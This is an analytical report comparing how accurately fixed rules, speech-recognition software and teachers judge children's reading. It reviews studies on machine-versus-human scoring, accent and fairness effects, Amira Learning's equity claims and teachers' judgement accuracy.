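Averaging two estimates can also be less accurate than using the better one alone. If one estimate has a standard error of 10 and the other 20, and their errors are unrelated, the simple average has a standard error of 11.2. Giving the better estimate four times the weight reduces the standard error to 8.9. To choose sensible weights, a school has to know how accurate its teachers and its software are, and few schools will have measured both.

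### Rules against experts

Someone still has to combine the estimates, and some people have long argued that it shouldn't be an expert. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that a fixed rule predicts what a person will do at least as well as a trained professional with the same facts.

One of Meehl's examples came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who studied parole in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess scored each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as having held a job, and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts that this simple sum did at least as well as two prison psychiatrists.

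Later reviews mostly support Meehl's conclusion, including two that Recht summarises. William Grove and colleagues (2000) found the rule clearly more accurate in 46 percent of 136 comparisons and the expert in fewer than 6 percent, with little difference in the rest. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that 52 percent of 48 comparisons favoured the rule and 10 percent favoured the expert.

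*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, is the closest of these reviews to education. Rules' predictions of students' grades had an average correlation of 0.58 with the actual grades, compared with 0.48 for experts' predictions. For other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree, the two were almost equal, at 0.47 for rules and 0.46 for experts. Under the strictest statistical correction, the rules' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes reviewed, but experts did not outperform the rules on any of them.

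Kuncel and colleagues think experts are good at gathering information but weak at combining it, because they give the same fact more weight in one case than in the next, usually without gaining accuracy. A formula that imitates an expert's past judgements tends to predict better than the expert, because it applies the expert's weights every time. The weights don't need to be especially good. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examined rules whose weights came from intuition or other rough methods. Meijer and colleagues report that giving every factor equal weight often works almost as well as calculating the best weights.

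Rules have done less well in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that they are "rarely superior to clinical judgment". Usually one method missed fewer cases and the other raised fewer false alarms. This evidence may be more relevant to screening than Meehl's, since a school wants to know whether a child has a difficulty now, and most of Meehl's cases concerned what a person would do later.

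### What a teacher can add to a rule

Meehl's result depends on three conditions that Recht sets out. The question must have a few possible answers, the rule and the expert must have the same machine-readable data, and they must be compared on their average success. Under those conditions, the result is almost a matter of arithmetic. Suppose 40 percent of the children who read 59 words correctly in January with 94 percent accuracy turn out to need help. Someone who knows only those two numbers about a child can't, on average, do better than to forecast a 40 percent chance that the child will need help.

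A teacher who sees the child every day has far more information than two numbers. Meehl anticipated this objection with the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the 90 percent. Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice such facts, but said someone should count how often they are right when they claim to have found one.

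In many of the studies that Kuncel and colleagues reviewed, the experts had more information than the rule and still did worse. The expert's correlation was higher in only one of the review's 25 samples, a 1964 study where faculty members rated 38 students. Most of the other experts were assessors, counsellors or interviewers, who had far less contact with each person than a primary teacher has with a pupil. The results may therefore not carry over to teachers, but they don't show that teachers would do better than a rule either.

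Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew their students better, five advisers in a college advising scheme at Georgia State University. In *Discretion in the Loop*, they analysed records of 5,269 meetings between students and these advisers, who also had risk alerts from software. They tested whether the advisers' actions were related to students' later results in ways that the data available to an algorithm couldn't explain. They estimate that about two in three actions were plausibly "expertly targeted", and the advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. However, passing the test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it. The researchers also couldn't compare the advisers' choices with the software's past risk scores, which were unavailable.

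Teachers get quick feedback on some of their decisions, an advantage that many of Meehl's experts lacked. Meijer and colleagues, drawing on work by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, explain that intuition becomes trustworthy when a situation is predictable and people find out quickly whether they were right. A teacher who chooses too hard a book finds out within a few pages, but one who decides that a quiet six-year-old doesn't need a dyslexia assessment may not find out for years, when the child may be in someone else's class.

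This suggests different answers for different parts of the job. When a teacher has only a sheet of scores for speed, accuracy and comprehension, Meehl's argument applies almost in full, and a fixed rule should sort children near a cut-off more consistently than the teacher would. When the teacher knows that the child had a fever or a broken headset, the test result is suspect, and retesting will usually give a better level than guessing how much the fever or headset lowered the score. Deciding what to teach next is an open question with no short list of answers, and Meehl himself thought expertise indispensable for such questions.

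*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Automation is likely to do better when the person and the model have roughly the same information. If the person may know more, the task is to find out when each is more accurate.

A school can also include the teacher's judgement in the rule. Meijer and colleagues describe a method in which the expert gives an overall rating on the same scale as the other information, and the rating is added to the calculation. In their review of the evidence, this has little effect on accuracy, provided the rating doesn't get a large weight, and it gives experts some sense of control. Alternatively, the expert can use the calculated score as an anchor and change the final result, as with an override. Meijer and colleagues expect experts to like this method better, but they also expect it to be less accurate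 than a rule that nobody can overrule. Their evidence comes mainly from choosing employees and students, and a rating based on months of listening to a child read might deserve more weight than one based on an interview.

### Consistent scores can still measure the wrong thing

Every calculation so far rests on the assumption that the score is valid, meaning that it measures reading. High reliability and close agreement can't establish this. A child's shoe size, for example, is a highly reliable measurement, and two adults with a ruler would agree on it almost perfectly. Across a whole primary school it would even correlate with reading scores, because older children have bigger feet and read better. But nobody would use it to choose a child's books, because it doesn't measure reading.

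Reliability sets a limit on validity. Except by chance, the correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a test has a reliability of 0.90, even the judgements of a teacher who knew every child's true reading ability would correlate with its scores at only about 0.95. So when studies compare teachers with a test, some of the apparent error in the teachers' judgements is error in the test. But a highly reliable score can still fall far below this limit as a measure of comprehension. Among the sixth-graders whom Valencia and colleagues tested, words correct per minute correlated with comprehension at only about 0.48.

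A high kappa between a program and a teacher likewise shows only that they mark words the same way. If both count an English learner's accent as misreading, they will agree but both underestimate how well the child reads. The standard error doesn't include this mistake, because it covers only error that varies from one test to the next. Testing the child every week would narrow the range around the score, but the score would still be too low.

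## Studies that compare machine scores with human scores

Researchers most often test scoring software by having people and a program mark the same readings. The two usually give a child similar totals, but they agree much less about which words the child misread.

### Total scores

Balogh and colleagues found that software could score adults' reading much as people did. Downey and colleagues, who worked for the testing company Pearson, later tried it with children. At a summer school in San Jose, California, 95 children from first to third grade each read three passages into a mobile phone. Four teachers who had just had two days of training scored the readings live. Three experts later scored the recordings and could replay any part of them. The researchers used the median of the three experts' scores.

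The software's scores correlated above 0.98 with both the teachers' and the experts' scores. On average, the software's scores were within one word of the experts', and the teachers' were about one word higher than the experts'. Teachers left nine readings without a score, including three in which the child seems to have skipped lines. Before comparing the scores, the researchers subtracted the words that teachers had counted after the recording stopped, so the results leave out a source of classroom error.

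A program's scores can differ from a teacher's by more than a correlation of 0.98 suggests. A fixed difference doesn't affect correlation, so a program that gave every child ten words too many could still correlate perfectly with the teacher. Random differences lower it only slightly, because children's scores vary so widely. Second-graders' scores have a standard deviation of about 37 words, so a program whose scores typically differed from the teacher's by seven or eight words would still have a correlation of 0.98.

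The difference between the machine and human scores for each child is more useful to a school. *Supporting Literacy Assessment in West Africa* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2023) reports this difference for 60 recordings from a school network in Ghana. The pupils were aged 13 to 18, most of them spoke English as a second or third language, and they read passages written for fourth-graders. Their average score was 110 words correct per minute from Whisper, with no extra training, and 113 from human raters. For a single pupil, the two scores differed by 5 words on average, which is less than the typical error of about 10 words in a one-minute score. However, the researchers chose the recordings partly for their sound quality, and teenagers' voices are easier to recognise than six-year-olds'.

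A study in Türkiye tested a task closer to the decisions schools make. Two experts and a speech recogniser marked 120 fourth-graders' readings of a grade-level text. The software was at least 93 percent as successful as the experts at sorting the children into good and poor readers.

These studies do not show what a school would lose by replacing an adult who marks on the spot. Nese and Kamata, in *High Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) Word Scores*, tested this with American children in grades 2 to 4. Trained assessors marked each reading live, and software marked the recording. Other assessors then marked the recording in a quiet room with headphones, and their marks served as the standard. The live assessors agreed with this standard on 97 to 99 percent of words, and the software on 73 to 94 percent.

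The software did worst on the kind of one-minute passage schools already use. It agreed with the standard on 73 percent of words in second grade and 85 percent in third and fourth grade. On shorter passages, which the children read to the end, its agreement was 89 to 94 percent. It was also less consistent than the live assessors from one reading to the next. Nese and Kamata still think the loss may be worth accepting, because one adult can supervise a whole class taking the test at once and the errors are less noticeable in the total score. Their recogniser is older than today's, but their design is still one of the best because it measures the live assessors against the same standard as the software.

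### Which words the child misread

A teacher planning a phonics lesson needs to know which errors a child made. *Automatic Assessment of Oral Reading Accuracy for Reading Diagnostics* (Molenaar, Tejedor-García and colleagues, 2023) tested six speech recognisers on recordings of 71 Dutch children aged 7 to 11 and compared the results with human transcripts. The children were reading texts at their own level and misread 371 of 13,149 words, or just under 3 percent.

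Results from four of the six systems show that overall agreement reveals little about errors. The middle column combines the rates the researchers published separately for correct and misread words.

| What the recogniser had to work with | Words judged the same way as in the human transcript | Misread words found |
|---|---|---|
| A general Dutch vocabulary | 77% | 84% |
| Whisper, without the printed text | 92% | 7% |
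| The printed text only | 97% | 18% |
| The printed text and transcripts of what the children said | 98% | 55% |

The system that found the most errors agreed least with the human scores, because it also marked as wrong almost a quarter of the words that children had read correctly. The system with 98 percent agreement used a vocabulary that included the mistakes these same children had made, which no school could provide. It still missed 166 of the 371 misread words. A system given only the printed text missed more than four in five misread words, yet its agreement was only one percentage point lower.

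Molenaar and colleagues think such a system could still be useful if a school combined the results of several readings. That would reduce random mistakes, but not the errors of a program that regularly marks misread words as correct.

Because correctly read words are so common, the Dutch researchers prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which can be interpreted like kappa. The student thesis *On the possibility of using pre-trained ASR-models to help assess oral reading* (2024) tested a version of Whisper on children's reading and found that 89 percent of the model's judgements were right, but the coefficient was only 0.54.

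Van der Velde ran a larger Dutch study, with 653 children in grades 2 and 3 at 19 schools. The children read word lists and passages to SERDA, a program that van der Velde and colleagues had developed. On the word lists, the adults running the test marked errors in an app as the children read. SERDA flagged 93 percent of the words the adults marked as errors, but it also flagged 31 percent of the words they accepted. Only about three in ten of the words it flagged had also been marked as errors by an adult.

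Some of those apparent false alarms may have been real errors, since any word the adult didn't mark counted as correct. The adults also said that children read the passages too fast to mark live. Two linguistics graduates therefore transcribed recordings of 18 passage readings. SERDA found 76 percent of the reading errors in these transcripts and rejected 14 percent of the correct words, with a coefficient of 0.55. Both graduates transcribed three of the readings, and their coefficient with each other was 0.59. On this small sample, the software agreed with the graduates almost as well as they agreed with each other.

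SERDA's totals were more useful than its individual marks. Its passage scores correlated at 0.80 with the levels teachers had assigned using the standard Dutch passage test. Van der Velde also combined several SERDA scores with the child's grade to predict which of three proficiency bands the child was in, with a weighted kappa of 0.73. Van der Velde considers this good enough to inform teaching but advises against immediate use for high-stakes decisions.

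SERDA was too strict, while the text-only system in the earlier Dutch study was too lenient, so a school can't assume that software errs in a particular direction. Depending on the program, a teacher may need to check the words a strict one rejected or the words a lenient one accepted.

Expression is harder to score, and people disagree about it too. *Can ASR generate valid measures of child reading fluency?* (Harmsen, van Hout and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 measures of phrasing, smoothness and pacing calculated using speech recognition with the same measures calculated from transcripts made by people. The study used 244 recordings of 131 Dutch children aged 6 to 13, and the two versions correlated strongly for 12 of the 15 measures. The software could therefore replace the transcriber for most of these measures, but the comparison doesn't test whether a teacher would call the same children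 expressive readers.

### Different tasks and different children

Screening tests for the youngest children often use single words and sounds. SoapBox Labs makes speech software for children that gives each spoken answer a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the test's designer chooses the score an answer needs to count as correct. In a 2026 comparison, researchers tested this software with 429 American kindergartners. Trained assessors scored the children live as they blended spoken parts into a word, named pictures and read single words.

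Machine and human scores agreed fairly well on naming pictures (kappa 0.72), less well on reading words (0.51) and hardly at all on blending (0.16). Those figures use a confidence score of 50 as the threshold. In the blending task, assessors accepted about 66 percent of the answers and the software about 23 percent. The researchers suggest that children pause and correct themselves while they put the sounds together, whereas the software is designed for continuous speech.

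Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. In word reading, raising it from 50 to 90 cut the share of accepted answers from 74 to 48 percent. The best threshold also differed from word to word. For "after", agreement was perfect at 50 and poor at 90, and for "light" it was zero at 50 and good at 90.

The researchers also compared Black and White children. At the threshold of 50, the results were:

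| Task | Accepted by assessors (White / Black) | Accepted by software (White / Black) | Kappa (White / Black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending sounds | 74% / 59% | 25% / 23% | 0.14 / 0.21 |
| Naming pictures | 69% / 53% | 64% / 53% | 0.69 / 0.73 |
| Reading words | 78% / 92% | 72% / 84% | 0.52 / 0.39 |

On the blending task, the gap between Black and White children was 15 points with the assessors and 2 with the software. The researchers suggest the assessors may have been biased, but the software rejected about three-quarters of all answers, which left little room for a gap. The picture task is more informative because the software accepted nearly as many answers as the assessors did. Both accepted the same share of Black children's answers, but the software accepted 5 points fewer of White children's. Either the assessors accepted too many of White children's answers or the software accepted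 too few. A more careful third marking could have settled this, but the study didn't include one.

On word reading, Black children scored higher with both methods. Their lower kappa needs careful interpretation because kappa tends to fall when nearly every answer is correct, and 92 percent of theirs were. At the threshold of 50, the difference in kappa between the groups could easily have been due to chance. At 80 and 90, the difference was statistically significant, with lower agreement for Black children.

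Race is also only a rough guide to dialect, and the study recorded the race parents reported for their children rather than how the children spoke. Speakers of African American English may leave out a final "r" or "g", and six of the picture names end in one of those letters. Agreement was very poor for "ladder" but good for "feather" and "sinking", so the endings alone don't explain the poor result for "ladder".

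Evidence on accents comes mostly from studies of transcription. Henkel and colleagues found that Whisper's word error rate was 13.5 percent on the Ghanaian recordings and 10.2 percent on 45 recordings of American children, though background noise may account for some of the gap. They also cite a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, in which commercial recognisers made many more mistakes with Black Americans than with White Americans. Researchers have found that the accuracy of Dutch recognisers also differs by speakers' regional or foreign accent, age and gender.

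One of the Ghanaian examples shows why these differences are hard to remove. A pupil read "rushing water" correctly. The recogniser wav2vec 2.0, which stays closer to the sounds, transcribed it as "russian water", but Whisper transcribed the first word as "rushing". Whisper tends to choose the likely word, which kept this pupil from losing a mark because of an accent but also hides misreadings, as with Maya's "hall". Making a recogniser stricter about errors may therefore also make it penalise accents more, so developers need to measure both effects.

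There is even less evidence on children with speech disorders. Downey and colleagues included children with known speech disorders and a number of English learners in their telephone study, but did not analyse either group separately. None of the other studies in this section reports results for children with speech disorders, so parents of a child with a stammer have no accuracy figure to consult.

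### Amira Learning's evidence of fairness

The most detailed figures for separate groups of children come from *Delivering Equity*, a May 2026 white paper in which Amira Learning argues that its own test treats every group fairly. Outsiders can't easily check this because companies don't publish their results on standard test recordings, as Dong and colleagues point out.

The main comparison took place in seven Texas schools in spring 2026. People marked 1,827 readings (301,858 words) by children from kindergarten to fifth grade and agreed with Amira on 96.9 percent of the words. The average kappa was about 0.70. The white paper describes the results as "independently reviewed", but the reviewer was the company's chief AI scientist.

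These figures are close to those in the previous section's invented example, in which the program missed 30 percent of the misread words. If Amira's disagreements divide evenly between missed errors and false alarms, it also misses nearly three in ten misread words. Amira Learning doesn't report the two kinds of mistake separately, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

People and software agreed on 97.2 percent of the words read by native speakers of English and 95.8 percent of those read by other children. The rate of disagreement was therefore 50 percent higher for the other children (4.2 percent compared with 2.8 percent). The company calls the 1.4-point difference "within the noise floor" of such studies, but with so many words, random variation in single words would produce a difference of only about a tenth of a point. The true uncertainty is larger because disagreements cluster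 in particular children and recordings, but the company gives no margin of error.

First language is also a weak substitute for English learner status. A child who speaks Spanish at home may be fluent in English, and grouping fluent children with beginners could hide a larger problem among the beginners.

Amira Learning has also tested its software on recordings that it kept out of training. The software matched expert marks on 95.6 percent of words for African American children, 95.1 percent for English learners, 95.0 percent for other American children and 94.2 percent for pupils outside the United States. The similar results across groups are encouraging, but the company gives neither a kappa nor the share of words the children misread, so the rates don't show how many of the children's errors the software caught.

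The correlation between machine and human total scores ranged from 0.990 to 0.997 across the groups. If the software scored everyone in one group too low by the same amount, that group's correlation would not fall, so the company would also need to publish the average difference between human and machine scores for each group.

The company attributes most of the remaining disagreements to poor sound, wrong pupil data or failure to follow the test's rules. Its two examples, both from Texas, are a child who was talking about something other than the text and an English learner whose microphone was in the wrong position. These are plausible reasons for individual mistakes. But schools will still make noisy recordings, and the machine will still assign levels from them. An evaluation meant to predict everyday results should therefore use ordinary classroom recordings, including the faulty ones.

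### Reliability and biased questions

*Delivering Equity* also contains tables of reliability by gender, race, family income, home language and English learner status. Almost every figure is 0.90 or higher. For English learners, the test's internal consistency, or how closely the answers to its questions correlate, was 0.91 in kindergarten, 0.96 in first grade and 0.93 in second, compared with 0.91, 0.93 and 0.91 for other children.

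These results show that the test ranks children consistently within each group, but they can't show that it treats the groups alike. If the software deducted marks on every spoken question because a child had a strong accent, that child's scores on those questions would become more similar, which could raise internal consistency.

Agreement with human scorers is more relevant than internal consistency. It was higher for English learners than for other children in kindergarten (0.97 against 0.95) and second grade (0.98 against 0.97), but lower in first grade (0.91 against 0.94). Amira Learning highlights the high internal consistency for first-grade English learners but does not mention the lower agreement with human scorers.

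The company says it had at least 2,000 children in every subgroup, but its tables list only 1,607 low-income children and 1,111 children from Spanish-speaking homes across all three grades. The claim may refer to another sample.

Analysts can also test for differential item functioning, which means that a question is harder for one group than for another group of the same ability. They match children on overall ability and then compare their answers question by question. Suppose a reading test includes a passage about skiing. If children from one group do worse on that passage than equally able readers from another, the passage may be measuring familiarity with skiing.

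Amira Learning compared boys with girls, Black with White children, and Hispanic with White children. Between 0.8 and 5 percent of the questions showed a difference, depending on the grade and the groups. The highest rates came from comparing Black and White children, at 6 of 124 questions in kindergarten and 5 of 100 in second grade. The company treats 5 percent as the limit and says it removes or recalibrates questions that show a difference. It doesn't include a comparison between English learners and other children in its detailed results, although it marks that analysis as done in a later table.

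This method is good at finding unfair questions, but it can miss a penalty that affects the whole test. Suppose the software rejects one in ten correct answers from children with a certain accent, on every spoken question. This also lowers their estimated ability, so the analysis matches them with weaker readers who have the same estimate, and each question looks fair. Amira Learning argues that the analysis would reveal mistakes in speech scoring because it uses answers scored by the software. It would reveal scoring mistakes that were much more common on some questions than on others, but it could miss an even penalty.

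The company does publish more of this evidence than some of its rivals. According to *Delivering Equity*, the publisher of DIBELS gave California a reliability of 0.70 for Hispanic kindergartners and no reliability figures for English learners. State reviewers have also rated Amira highly. Georgia's ranked it first in 2024, and it met all 17 of Oklahoma's mandatory criteria in 2025. These approvals show that the test's documentation meets a state's requirements, but they don't replace having outsiders mark recordings of English learners.

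### The New Mexico comparison

New Mexico's schools replaced a keyboard-based test with Amira's voice-scored one between the 2024 and 2025–26 school years, and critics argued that the new test would disadvantage English learners. Amira Learning compared mid-year results from before and after. The share of English learners who scored below the 20th percentile, and so counted as struggling, fell from 54 to 40 percent. Among other pupils, it fell from 29 to 24 percent. The company argues that if its software misheard English learners, more of them should have scored below the 20th percentile.

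It also compared the percentage of pupils who reached proficiency.

| Grade | English learners, before and after | Other pupils, before and after | Gap in percentage points | English learners' rate as a share of other pupils' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 10.4% → 16.7% | 31.4% → 40.3% | 21.0 → 23.6 | 33% → 41% |
| Grade 1 | 13.0% → 21.0% | 31.4% → 35.6% | 18.4 → 14.6 | 41% → 59% |
| Grade 5 | 8.6% → 22.5% | 30.9% → 38.7% | 22.3 → 16.2 | 28% → 58% |
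| Kindergarten to grade 5 | 14.7% → 24.6% | 32.7% → 40.1% | 18.0 → 15.5 | 45% → 61% |

The figures count against a prediction that English learners' results would collapse under voice scoring. They are much weaker evidence that the software interprets these children's speech fairly, because the whole test changed, including the scoring. The old test may have been especially hard on English learners for reasons unrelated to scoring, such as the vocabulary in its questions. A new test could remove that disadvantage, add a smaller one by misinterpreting their speech, and still flag fewer of them.

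The group of pupils also changed, from 79,851 in the earlier results to 59,075 in the later ones, a fall of 26 percent. If the schools or pupils missing from the second year included many weaker English learners, the gap would narrow without any child reading better. The company doesn't compare the two groups or follow the same children from one test to the other.

Amira Learning also says that it is still refining how the new test's scores translate into grade standards. It expects this to affect the proficiency rates but not the ratio between the two groups. However, the ratio can change too. Suppose scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The first year's rates of 14.7 and 32.7 percent then imply that the average English learner scored 0.6 standard deviations below the average of the other pupils. If everyone's reading stays the same but the standard becomes easier,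 so that 40.1 percent of the other pupils pass, 19.7 percent of English learners will pass. Their rate will have risen from 45 to 49 percent of the other pupils' rate.

An easier standard would therefore explain about 4 of the 16 points by which the ratio rose. It could explain more in kindergarten, where, by the same calculation, 15.4 percent of English learners would be expected to pass, close to the 16.7 percent who did. This matters because the company says that kindergarten and first grade depend most on spoken answers and are where any bias should be clearest. In kindergarten, the gap in percentage points grew from 21.0 to 23.6. In first grade, the gap narrowed on both measures, which is better evidence for the company.

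In some of its summaries, the company claims more than its table supports. It says that first grade improved the most, with an 18-point rise in the ratio, but the ratio rose by 25 points in fourth grade and 30 in fifth. It also says that English learners' disadvantage fell by 36 percent overall. The ratio rose by 36 percent, from 45 to 61, but its distance from equality fell by 29 percent, and the gap in percentage points fell by 14 percent.

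In a white paper, Amira Learning concedes that the New Mexico analysis doesn't prove its voice scoring free of bias, and that error analyses by accent are still under way. Yet it also calls the suspicion of bias "disproven by 7 separate definitive analyses". A more direct check would be to have trained listeners score a random sample of English learners' recordings from New Mexico without seeing Amira's scores. Giving the same children both tests within a few weeks would also separate the effect of the test from changes in the pupils.

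### The limits of agreement

Even a well-run comparison depends on the people whose scores serve as the standard. Van der Velde cites 2026 research by Harmsen and colleagues, who found that high-stakes word-reading tests need at least three raters for reliable scores. Few of these comparisons used that many, so some apparent software mistakes may be the raters' own. Agreement can also be high when a company trains and tests its software on scores from people who follow the same rules, even if those rules are mistaken about accents.

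Agreement on words or totals also doesn't show how many children would get a different level. In the Ghanaian study, software and people differed by 5 words on average. With differences of that size, if a person scores a child 4 words above the cut-off, there is about a one in four chance that the software will score the child below it. For a child 20 words above, the chance is close to zero. To know who would lose or gain extra lessons, a school needs results for children near the cut-off, which most of these studies don't report.

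The human scorers in these studies were also doing only part of a teacher's job. They marked words, often for children they had never met, and their scores didn't include whether a child understood the story or what the child had managed in class the week before. Software that matches these scorers can take over the marking. To find out whether it could replace a teacher's judgement, researchers would have to ask teachers to estimate how well their pupils read, then check those estimates and the software's scores against a separate test.

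## Studies of how accurately teachers judge reading

Researchers have often tested how accurately teachers judge reading. They ask teachers to estimate how well each pupil reads, give the pupils a separate test, and calculate the correlation between the teachers' estimates and the test scores. They usually call this correlation "judgement accuracy", although it measures only part of accuracy.

### The average correlation

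In 2012, Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller combined 75 studies and reported an average correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgements and pupils' test results. In *Teachers' judgment accuracy*, Kaufmann (2024) reanalysed those studies along with older and newer ones, for a total of 122 studies and 85,878 pupils. Kaufmann gave larger studies more weight and found an average correlation of 0.58. Judgements of language and mathematics were about equally accurate, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.59.

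A correlation of 0.58 is far better than guessing, but it leaves plenty of disagreement about individual children. If a teacher and a test each pick out the weakest 20 readers among 100 children, and both sets of scores follow bell curves, only about 10 children will be on both lists.

The results also vary widely between studies. According to *Absolute and Relative Judgment Accuracy*, the correlations in the 2012 review ranged from −0.03 to 0.84. Some of that spread is chance, since small studies produce erratic results. After removing this chance variation, Kaufmann still expects the correlation to fall between 0.42 and 0.74 in the middle 80 percent of studies.

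Few of the explanations researchers have tried account for the differences. The 2012 review found higher correlations when teachers knew which test their judgements would be compared with, and when they rated the specific skill the test measured. Reed, Reeger and colleagues (2023) note in *The Accuracy of U.S. Middle School Teachers' Judgment of Student Reading Abilities* that it made no difference whether teachers rated pupils, ranked them or predicted their scores.

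Nearly all these studies use a single judgement for each pupil, so they can't show whether a teacher knows which of two texts a child has understood. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* points out this limitation. Knowing which text a child understood matters more for choosing the next book than knowing where the child ranks in the class.

### Why a good ranking can still give the wrong levels

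Teachers' estimates, like software's scores, can correlate closely with test results and still put children at the wrong level. Suppose that in January two teachers estimate how many words five second-graders will read correctly in a minute. At that point in the year, DIBELS recommends intensive support for a child who reads fewer than 59.

| Child | Test score | First teacher's estimate | Second teacher's estimate |
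|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 60 | 55 |
| Ben | 54 | 74 | 62 |
| Chloe | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Dev | 86 | 106 | 78 |
| Ella | 100 | 120 | 85 |

Both teachers' estimates correlate perfectly with the test. But the first teacher estimates every child's score 20 words too high, so neither Ana nor Ben would get intensive support. The second teacher gets the class average right but underestimates how much the children differ, so Ben would still not get that support.

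Reed and colleagues summarised earlier work, mostly from the United States, Canada and Australia. In that work, researchers more often found that teachers overestimated their pupils' reading, but some found that teachers underestimated it.

Teachers make such errors partly because they compare children with their classmates. Schmitterer and Brod (2021), in *Which Data Do Elementary School Teachers Use to Determine Reading Difficulties*, studied 64 German teachers and 697 third-graders. When two children had the same test score, the one in the stronger class was more likely to get a recommendation for extra help. This may be reasonable if a school must divide help within each class. It is a problem when a district wants a reading level to mean the same thing in every school, which is one of the better arguments for a common test.

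### How much one teacher differs from another

*Teachers' judgment accuracy of students' reading comprehension in inclusive primary schools* (Hertel, Urton and colleagues, 2024) compared the ratings of 97 German teachers with the test scores of 1,693 pupils in grades 2 to 4. The pupils took a timed test in which they matched words to pictures, completed sentences and answered questions about short texts. Their teachers rated the same three skills from 0 to 10.

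On average, a teacher's ratings correlated with the test scores at 0.44 for words, 0.59 for sentences and 0.58 for texts. The word ratings averaged 8.9 out of 10, so teachers gave many children nearly the same rating. The test was also timed, so a teacher who rates a slow but accurate reader highly for words is not obviously wrong.

The teachers hardly distinguished between the three skills. Their ratings for sentences and texts correlated at 0.90, while the children's scores on those parts of the test correlated at 0.72. Across all the pupils, the teachers' text ratings correlated slightly better with the word scores than their word ratings did (0.44 compared with 0.37). They seem to have recorded one general impression of each child as a reader. That may be enough to choose who needs a closer look, but it won't show whether a child needs work on decoding or on vocabulary.

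The correlation between individual teachers' ratings and the text scores ranged from −0.28 to 0.90. A negative correlation means the teacher tended to rate weaker readers higher. This range probably exaggerates the differences between teachers, because each rated only about 17 children. If every teacher had a true correlation of 0.58, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 0.16 across teachers, and the actual figure was 0.20. Hertel and colleagues still found differences that chance was unlikely to explain, but they couldn't tell what the better judges had in common.

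The choice of pupils affects the result too. Reed and colleagues asked 12 American teachers to rate 97 pupils in grades 6 to 8 and found that the ratings predicted test performance poorly. However, the study included only pupils who had scored between the 10th and 60th percentiles on the previous year's state test, and children who read at similar levels are much harder to rank. A correlation of 0.58 across all pupils would fall to about 0.29 among pupils chosen from that range on the same test. The low accuracy still matters to schools, because many decisions about extra help concern children in the lower half of this range.

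### How many struggling readers teachers notice

Sensitivity and specificity are more useful than a correlation for decisions about extra help. Virinkoski, Lerkkanen and colleagues (2018) calculated both for Finnish first-graders in *Teachers' Ability to Identify Children at Early Risk for Reading Difficulties*. Testers checked the children's skills in August, as they started school, and class teachers and special education teachers later rated the same skills. The researchers counted a rating of a "mild" or "clear" problem as a flag, and a test score in roughly the lowest 15 percent as a difficulty.

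| Who judged | Skill | Children with a difficulty whom teachers flagged | Other children whom teachers left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class teachers | Naming letters | 4 of 13 | 28 of 31 |
| Class teachers | Hearing the first sound of a word | 2 of 12 | 28 of 30 |
| Class teachers | Blending sounds | 7 of 15 | 19 of 27 |
| Special education teachers | Naming letters | 10 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Special education teachers | Hearing the first sound of a word | 6 of 14 | 16 of 19 |
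| Special education teachers | Blending sounds | 8 of 11 | 13 of 24 |

Across the three skills, class teachers noticed 13 of 40 difficulties and special education teachers noticed 24 of 43. The special education teachers also raised more false alarms (28 percent, compared with 15 percent for class teachers), so part of their advantage came from flagging more children.

These numbers are small, and the timing puts the teachers at a disadvantage. Most returned their ratings in December, and some not until February. Finnish spelling is so regular that most children learn to decode accurately within a few months of starting school. A child who knew few letters in August may have known nearly all by December, in which case the teacher was right to report no problem.

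In a second Finnish sample, special education teachers flagged all 26 children with poor letter knowledge, but also 33 of the 43 others. The teachers rated only children who already received part-time special education. The cut-off was also low, since a child counted as having a difficulty only if they could name 14 or fewer of 29 letters. If a teacher reported a "mild problem" in a child who knew 16 letters, the study counted this as a false alarm, even though the child did not know the other 13.

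The German third-grade teachers in Schmitterer and Brod's study also flagged many children. Without a fixed procedure, they said that about a quarter of the pupils definitely needed help with reading and another quarter possibly did. The researchers compared these decisions with several tests, including one in which children read short passages silently and answered questions.

| Teacher's decision about extra help | No difficulty on the test | Mild difficulty | Severe difficulty |
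|---|---|---|---|
| Not necessary | 321 | 22 | 9 |
| Possibly necessary | 116 | 26 | 30 |
| Definitely necessary | 72 | 42 | 59 |

Teachers missed only 9 of the 98 children with a severe difficulty, but 188 of the 345 children they flagged had no difficulty on this test. If a school helped only the "definitely necessary" group, it would leave out 39 of the 98 children with a severe difficulty and include 72 children with none. How good these teachers seem at spotting weak readers therefore depends largely on how the school treats the children they rated "possibly".

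The teachers' decisions agreed more closely with a spelling test than with any of the reading tests. Agreement, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.56 for spelling, 0.42 for reading texts and 0.28 for reading words. Yet the teachers said they relied mainly on reading skills, and none of them added spelling to the list of information they used. Teachers can look again at a written spelling mistake but hear a misread word only once, so a recording of the child reading could give them more direct evidence of the skill they are trying to judge.

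Teachers may also overlook children who read slowly but understand what they read. Khatib-Abbas and Lipka (2025), in *Teacher identification of reading difficulties among Arabic-speaking third graders in Israel*, tested 112 pupils taught by 58 teachers. The teachers identified 80 percent of the children who were weak in both fluency and comprehension, but none of the roughly 13 who were weak only in fluency. This was a pilot study with few children in each group. Still, a timed reading would probably detect this kind of difficulty, which a conversation about the story could easily miss.

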